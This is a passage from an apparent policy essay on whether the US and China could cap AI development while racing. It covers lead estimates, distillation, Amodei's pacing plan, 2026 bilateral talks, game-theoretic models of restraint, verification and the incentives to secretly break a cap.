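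The last objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. A country that slows down by almost its full lead has little room for error, and it sees only the models its rivals release. However, the most likely error is that it underestimates its lead. American companies often keep their best models private for months, while there is some evidence that Chinese companies release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead estimated from public models.

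An American company that fell behind could move compute back into research. If it were three months behind the Chinese developer and progressing 1.9 times as fast, it would catch up after about 3.3 months. This holds only if better AI does little to speed up research. In a strong intelligence explosion, the Chinese developer would already have better AI doing its research, and the American company's lead in compute might not be enough to catch up.

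### How much China gains by following

ChinaTalk adds another reason why the United States may be able to slow down without losing its lead. Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, but ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work.

The estimate builds on calculations by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute, the American companies should have a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months.

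The 13-month figure depends little on the exact chip count. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 16-to-1 advantage equals 14.4 months of growth, and Parrack's 9-to-1 advantage equals 11.5. The distillation estimate is weaker because it relies on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's own experiments with its R1 model.

ChinaTalk prefers the term *drafting*, after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. The term covers distillation, imitation and theft, but also waiting a few months to buy training data and practice tasks for a fraction of what the leader paid. ChinaTalk therefore suspects drafting is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

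Suppose American developers halve their speed while Chinese developers have the resources to continue at the old full speed. If everything China has copied so far gives it a permanent advantage, it is 6.5 months behind and catches up after 13 months. If it has to copy again for each new model, it can pass the Americans only with its own resources, which leave it 13 months behind, so it needs 26 months to catch up. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because a stolen algorithm stays useful but developers can learn less and less from old models.

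ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's claim that early evidence shows new safeguards against copying have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, although Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards work, the American lead should grow towards 13 months. But Chinese progress would then depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would do less to slow China.

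### Amodei's proposal

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* contains the most prominent plan to slow down while staying ahead. Under this plan, democratic countries would slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. Amodei wants to keep that lead "as large as possible, to give us the breathing room we need" (quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*), through tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

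The plan leaves room for a later agreement with China. Anthropic has argued that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if the United States first defends its compute advantage. The naval treaty is some evidence for this, since Japan accepted a lower limit partly because it could not win an unlimited race.

Qian, a researcher at GovAI, objects that nobody has decided how large a lead is enough. People in Washington told her that the United States should first get further ahead and would then be comfortable slowing down, but none could give her a clear figure. She thinks the answer depends more on fear than on measurement. In public debate, people treat China's strengths in other fields as evidence that it is about to win in AI, even though its models have repeatedly trailed in tests. "Get ahead first" could therefore become a permanent argument against any limit on speed.

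Export controls lengthen the United States' lead by slowing the follower. The United States could also lengthen its lead by using AI to speed up its own research, but pacing is meant to restrain that process. Amodei's plan could avoid this conflict by specifying in advance how many months of lead would start a slowdown and how many would end it.

### The answers from Washington and Beijing

The American government has adopted the part of Amodei's plan that lengthens the lead but rejected the part that slows development. Its AI plan is titled "Winning the Race", as 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* notes, and David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, argued that with a lead of six to nine months "every month counts". In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Trump rejects "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the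 technology, though he adds that it needs careful watching. The White House Accord does not limit the speed of development either.

However, Trump has also said that both he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He did not say which ones, and in the same week his government took steps towards restricting China's chips.

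China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's essay as fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times called it a Cold War playbook, according to an opinion article in The Brussels Times. The article explains why China would refuse a general slowdown. China is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States and can connect new data centres with less local opposition, so a slowdown now would cap its AI development just as these advantages were becoming clearer. It would also preserve the American lead.

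This objection applies to some caps more than to others. A limit on growth or a proportional cut would preserve the American lead, and export controls would widen it. An equal ceiling would let China catch up within a few years, so the American government would be less willing to accept it. The naval powers dealt with a similar conflict through unequal limits and concessions on bases. A comparable bargain on AI might give China access to more chips in exchange for a limit on research compute, but the United States would have to loosen the controls it has just tightened.

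If China's leaders expect the new controls to leave them further behind, they have a reason to negotiate soon, as Japan did in 1922. But if they expect to match US production of AI chips in ten years, they can wait for better terms.

### What the talks had produced by December 2026

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the two governments' first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Trump and Xi met later that month, both sides announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

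By mid-November the incident channel was still not working. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent had said the next talks would cover how to warn each other of safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems. In the days before the presidents met again, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, and the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips. A Chinese spokeswoman responded to the declaration by criticising closed and exclusive groupings.

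Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that week and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described this as a major achievement, but it did not appear in any written statement. He also stressed that competition would continue, and argued in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

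The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the second dialogue. By then the chip rule had strained relations. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that China's commerce ministry said the rule broke the understandings between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures. But China also extended its pause on restricting critical mineral exports, and the presidents planned to meet again in December at a summit in Florida.

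The agreements from September and November set no limit on compute, speed or capability. Once the incident channel works, they may still reduce the risk that one side mistakes an accident for an attack. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the governments have yet to decide which operations the understanding on military decisions covers, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

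## Whether rivals would keep to a cap

No court could make the United States or China keep to a cap, so each would comply only while it expected to benefit. Companies are in the same position unless a law binds them. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange. It is one of two papers in which a pair of economists work out when rivals would hold back without an enforcer.

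### Two firms and a safety threshold

In their later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. A safety threshold marks the highest capability people can handle safely, and it rises at a constant rate *g*, measured as a fraction of full speed. With *g* = 0.5, safety research takes two years to prepare for what a firm can build in one.

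There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above, both firms face a hazard rate for a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

Suppose both firms start level at the threshold. They can race, which means developing at full speed, or pace themselves by rising with the threshold. A profit that starts at 1 a year, grows at rate *n* and faces a hazard rate *h* is worth

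1/(*r* − *n* + *h*)

today, where *r* is the discount rate. Let *r* be 0.10, and let profits grow by 0.06 a year if both firms race. If both pace themselves with *g* = 0.5, profits grow by only 0.03 but the hazard rate is zero, so pacing is worth 1/0.07, or 14.3. Racing is worth 1/(0.04 + *h*). At a hazard rate of 0.01 that comes to 20, and at 0.04 it comes to 12.5. Both firms are therefore better off pacing together if the hazard rate is above 0.03, or 3 per cent a year.

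This comparison shows which outcome the firms would prefer if they could choose one together. When each firm chooses for itself, its choice depends on how much it gains at the other's expense. A firm's own full-speed development raises its profit at a rate *α*, and its rival's development lowers that profit at a rate *β*. The difference, *α* − *β*, is the 0.06 in the example. If *α* is 0.10 and *β* is 0.04, and the hazard rate is the same everywhere above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's results give three regions.

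| Hazard rate above the threshold | Can both racing for good be an equilibrium? | Can both pacing for good be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3%, or (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Yes | No |
| 3% to 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5%, or (1 − *g*)*α* | No | Yes |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth from speeding up together. Below it, either firm would abandon joint pacing, because racing guarantees it at least as much as it would get if both raced. The upper limit is the extra profit growth from speeding up alone. Above it, a leader at the threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the danger it avoids outweighs the profit it loses.

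Between the limits, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. At a hazard rate of 4 per cent, both prefer pacing (14.3 against 12.5). But if one firm is sure to race regardless, the other does better by racing too, which makes this another trust dilemma. A firm can make pacing more likely by threatening to race permanently if the other ever starts racing.

### Why the leader waits

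In the pacing equilibrium, if one firm starts ahead, the leader waits while the follower races to catch up. Only the most capable system creates danger in this model, so the follower adds no risk while it is behind, and it earns more as it catches up. If the follower slowed down, the leader would have to wait longer and might decide not to wait at all.

The leader may race for a time, even above the threshold, but it then stops until either safety research or its rival catches up. It loses profit and some of its lead while it waits, but once the firms are level, both pace themselves and the danger ends. If the leader is at the threshold and six months of full-speed work ahead, it can keep advancing at half speed while its rival closes the gap in a year.

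A leader far above the threshold may never stop development. Its existing systems would remain dangerous during a pause, so a long wait for safety research would mean losing growth while still facing the risk. Developers therefore have less reason to keep to a cap if it comes after they have gone well beyond what they can control.

If the hazard rate is below the upper limit, the leader also has no reason to wait for a rival that will keep racing once it catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that paces itself until such a rival catches up is about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start.

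This equilibrium ends in parity, so it conflicts with Amodei's aim of slowing down while keeping as large a lead as possible. A follower that expects the leader to stay ahead permanently has less reason to hold back too when it catches up.

Faster safety research makes racing harder to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the limits in the example fall from 3 to 1.2 per cent and from 5 to 2 per cent. But if the hazard rate is proportional to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as development. Patience never makes pacing harder to sustain, and it makes pacing easier to sustain when the hazard rate rises with that distance, because the worst dangers of a race then come late.

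The weakest part of the model is the threshold. Real developers do not know where it lies, and their safety spending affects how fast it rises. Two firms that disagreed about where it was could each believe the other had broken the cap. However, Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the damage from a disaster. A developer that also cared about the harm to others would find pacing more attractive.

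### How hidden progress weakens restraint

So far, each firm sees at once what the other is doing. AI companies, however, use their best models internally before they release them. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh let a firm's progress become visible, profitable and dangerous only after a delay of *L* years. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can then build up a lead of

*L*(1 − *g*)

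before its rival notices. If the delay is six months and *g* is 0.5, the lead is worth three months of full-speed work. The rival will start to race when it finds out, but the firm that broke away keeps the lead and the extra profit until a disaster happens.

For the numbers used above, their formulas give the longest delay at which joint pacing can last.

| Hazard rate above the threshold | Longest delay |
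|---|---|
| Below 3% | None |
| 3.1% | 9 months |
| 3.5% | 4 years |
| 4% | 9 years |
| 5% or more | Any |

These delays are long because profits in the example grow slowly. If every rate were ten times as high, the delays would be a tenth as long. Secrecy matters most when pacing is only slightly better than racing, since even a small secret lead then outweighs the benefit of restraint. When the danger is great enough, a firm paces itself even if it cannot see anything its rival is doing.

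Firms can therefore gain by committing to reveal internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having an outside evaluator, such as METR, work inside each company and report on unreleased models. This would help maintain a cap on companies if they all admitted the same evaluator, but governments would find it harder to accept inspectors from a rival state.

Visibility helps less when a developer doubts that its rival will ever stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and a firm wants to continue as long as the proportional gain in profit from more capability exceeds the hazard rate. If another year would add 20 per cent to profit at a hazard rate of 5 per cent, it continues. As the gains shrink or the danger grows, it reaches a point where it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. When each firm sees the other's decision immediately, neither goes beyond this point, because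 each knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop as well.

If each rival learns very slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. If they learn faster, both eventually stop, but they overshoot because each waits to confirm that the other has stopped before giving anything up.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects the other might be a fanatic that will never stop. The race always ends in disaster when trust is low, but two reasonable firms are very unlikely to race forever when trust is high. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, and somewhat better monitoring can make matters worse. If a firm would quickly see its rival stop, it loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping at once becomes worthwhile again only when monitoring is faster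 still. If governments improve monitoring a little without building trust, both rivals might therefore keep racing.

### When the race could end before anyone responds

Threats to resume racing can keep rivals to a cap only if there is time to carry them out. In other models, rivals have no chance to respond, which may be more realistic if AI research speeds up sharply.

Roussel and colleagues apply such a model to a moratorium on superintelligence. Each of two states either pauses or races. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, people have a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system. Losing control harms both states, and the harm is a multiple of the value of winning safely. The model also includes technological uncertainty, which is low when the capability needed for superintelligence is well known.

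The table gives results from their formulas for two equally capable states.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Cost above which a joint pause can last | Cost above which each state pauses even if the other races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, if a disaster is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, each state races even if the other pauses. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each does whatever it expects the other to do. Reducing the winner's advantage favours a pause because a state then loses less by coming second. More uncertainty also favours a pause because racing then does less to raise a state's chance of winning. A state that races against a paused rival raises its chance from 50 to 82 per cent when uncertainty is low, but only to 68 per cent when the uncertainty is doubled.

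Nearly equal states are the most likely to race together, yet an equal start also makes a joint pause easier for both to accept. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 a state gains by racing, and the other values are those in the first row. The leader is then willing to pause whenever the follower does, but the follower will join a pause only if the loss from a disaster exceeds 3.6, compared with 1.6 at parity. If the loss is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call *subversion*. The follower's higher threshold gives some support to the argument that a cap works better when it closes the gap.

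Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since late 2023. This evidence shows concern, but not that any government fears a disaster more than losing the race. Each state in the model also chooses only once, so the model is little help in predicting whether a pause would last for years.

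### When fear of coming second outweighs a shared danger

David Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which covers the moment when a developer could deploy a very powerful system. Suppose deployment costs 10 and the system has a 60 per cent chance of being safe. If it is safe, it is worth 100 to the developer that deploys first and nothing to the other. If it is unsafe, each developer loses 200.

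A developer that deploys first can expect 60 − 80 − 10, a loss of 30. If its rival deploys instead, it can expect a loss of 80, so deploying first is better by 50. If the disaster were ten times worse, the expected losses would be 750 and 800. The difference would still be 50, because the developer faces the same expected loss from the disaster whichever of them deploys. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a government that doesn't attack can expect to avoid the war, so a more destructive war makes attacking less attractive.

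The cancellation depends on assuming that if one developer waits, the other will deploy. Suppose the rival deploys with probability *q* and that otherwise nobody does. Waiting then has an expected loss of 80*q*, which is less than 30 if *q* is below 37.5 per cent. In the version with the worse disaster, waiting is better unless the developer is about 94 per cent sure that its rival will deploy. The size of the danger therefore does deter developers when they have some hope that their rival will wait, and a cap that both can check is one way to give them that hope.

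A developer's confidence in its own methods can weaken this effect. If it thinks its rival's system has only a 50 per cent chance of being safe, it expects to lose 100 if the rival deploys, and it will wait only if *q* is below 30 per cent. Tan calls this extra motive to be first a saviour premium, and sees this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman. The premium grows with the size of the disaster, so the people most worried about AI may be especially eager to be first.

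Sharing the prize would reduce the fear of coming second. In the example, if the developer that came second received more than about 42 per cent of the value of a safe system, neither developer would gain by rushing. But the commitment problem would make a promise to share hard to believe.

### Why parity makes breakout tempting

A developer that secretly breaks a cap can gain a lead roughly equal to its extra speed multiplied by the time rivals take to detect the breach and respond. For example, if a cap holds everyone to half speed and one developer secretly works at full speed, after six months it is ahead by three months of full-speed work.

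| Follower's gap before it cheats | Position after a three-month gain |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months ahead |
| 3 months | Level |
| 7 months | 4 months behind |

If China is six or seven months behind, a secret gain of three months does not change who leads. An equal cap would remove that protection, because once the two countries were level, either could take the lead with the same secret gain, and each would know that the other could. This is a problem for the case for a cap, which relies on parity to calm the race.

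The value of a lead depends on how far the cap is from transformative AI. If both developers are two years away at full speed, a three-month lead leaves the other plenty of time to respond, by racing or by the kind of sabotage that rivals already threaten. If they are two months away, a developer that broke the cap could finish before anyone noticed. A cap well below the level of transformative AI is therefore safer than one just below it.

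A given amount of cheating matters more under a lower cap, a drawback that Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin described for nuclear weapons in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). If two states have 1,000 missiles each and one hides another 50, the balance hardly changes. If each is allowed only 10, hiding 50 gives the cheater six times as many as its rival. Similarly, 10,000 hidden chips add 10% to a permitted stock of 100,000 but double a stock of 10,000. A low cap therefore requires inspectors to find smaller violations, though it also gives them more time.

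### What inspectors can check

Governments can most easily check physical things, such as data centres and chips. They can watch data centres by satellite and, because few suppliers make advanced chips, use sales records to estimate how many a country has. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors inside data centres could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide by examining the hardware and questioning employees. This is an advocate's judgement, and it assumes that both governments would admit the inspectors and that the inspectors would know about every large site.

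It is much harder to check what known chips are doing without people on site. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports no known prototype that could reliably show that a data centre is only running models and not training them. This matters most for a cap on the share of compute that goes into research, because the permitted and forbidden work would happen in the same buildings. Better algorithms are even harder to police, since a researcher can develop one with few chips and a stolen copy of a model fits on ordinary storage equipment.

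Imperfect checks can deter cheating if they are frequent enough. If inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of discovering a secret project in any month, they will take five months on average to find it, and the project has about a 26 per cent chance of staying hidden for six months. In the earlier example, five months of secrecy would yield a gain of two and a half months. That gain might be acceptable if the cap is far from the dangerous level, but not if the developers are close to that level.

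Even perfect verification would not remove the final danger Tan describes. The leader can be careful while it can verify that its rival is far from a usable system. But a follower that sees the leader is nearly finished knows it is about to lose, and may deploy an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a share of the prize for whoever comes second.

Much of the technical work could begin before any agreement. IFP recommends that the American government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and draw up joint guidelines on the risks of rapid progress. The dialogue now exists, but neither country has announced such work.

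### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also share benefits throughout the race, so the follower does not have to rely on a promise about what happens at the end. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) analyses a pact of this kind between two states. The follower gives up research on the dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries.

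In the model, research costs money and sometimes produces a discovery. It can also cause an accident that harms both states. Each new discovery by the more advanced state has a small chance of being transformative AI, which rewards the winner and harms the loser from then on. Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older discovery, so the gap stays constant. If the leader stops sharing or the follower resumes research, the pact ends and both states go back to racing.

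The follower gains a growing stock of technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and fewer accidents happen because only one state is experimenting.

Sharing knowledge with the follower can sustain a pact when paying it money would not. If the leader pays over time, it also moves further ahead, until the follower is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. The follower foresees this and refuses the pact or breaks it early. If the leader pays everything at once, the follower can take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to start racing again, so the leader has a lasting reason to honour the pact.

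The same logic limits the gap at which a pact is possible. In Stafford and Trager's example, a state that does research has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being transformative AI. The harm per period from losing the race is four times the benefit per period from winning it.

| Leader's gap, in discoveries | Follower | Leader |
|---|---|---|
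| 1 | Breaks the pact, because it has a good chance of overtaking | Would keep it |
| 2 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| 3 or more | Would keep it | Breaks it, because it is likely to win anyway |

Stafford and Trager call this a *Goldilocks effect*. It appears when ordinary AI discoveries are valuable enough that the follower would rather race than drop out, however far behind it is. If they are worth less, a distant follower gives up or accepts a pact, as supporters of a dominant leader hope. If they are very valuable, no gap between leader and follower makes a pact possible. AI products already earn their makers large revenues, so followers today probably have good reason to continue even with little chance of winning.

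High stakes can help such a pact, whereas in the moratorium model a pause is more likely when there is a smaller advantage from winning. When Stafford and Trager made losing only a quarter as harmful, the leader was unwilling to share, however large or small its lead. In a moratorium both sides stop, but here the leader continues and shares to protect itself against being overtaken, which is worthwhile only if losing would do it enough harm.

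The pact can survive some secrecy. In one extension of the model, the follower can do research in secret, but for some parameter values it still chooses not to, because research is expensive and an accident would reveal it. In another, the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader has to hand one over at fixed intervals. An unlucky leader may run out of discoveries to share, and the follower cannot tell bad luck from cheating, so the pact may collapse even if the leader has not cheated.

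The closest real case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should ban the spread of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without such weapons objected to giving up the option for nothing, and the final text of 1968 promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that these countries are not building bombs and helps them run their reactors safely. Stafford and Trager report that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in the negotiations, because several countries were close enough to a bomb to be worth a concession but not so close that they refused one.

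The evidence on the treaty is mixed. Security guarantees from allies also kept countries from building weapons. Some studies find that civilian nuclear assistance makes a weapons programme more likely. Sharing AI discoveries carries a similar and perhaps greater risk, since a method that improves a medical model may also improve a military one.

For the United States and China, a pact on these terms would also require China to accept second place in a technology as important as AI, and the United States to share discoveries while it is tightening controls on chips. The pact would not slow the leader, though the leader would be under less pressure and could work more carefully. Nobody knows how many discoveries in the model correspond to a lead of six or seven months, so it is unclear whether the present gap is so small that China would keep competing, so large that the United States would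 refuse to share, or somewhere in between.
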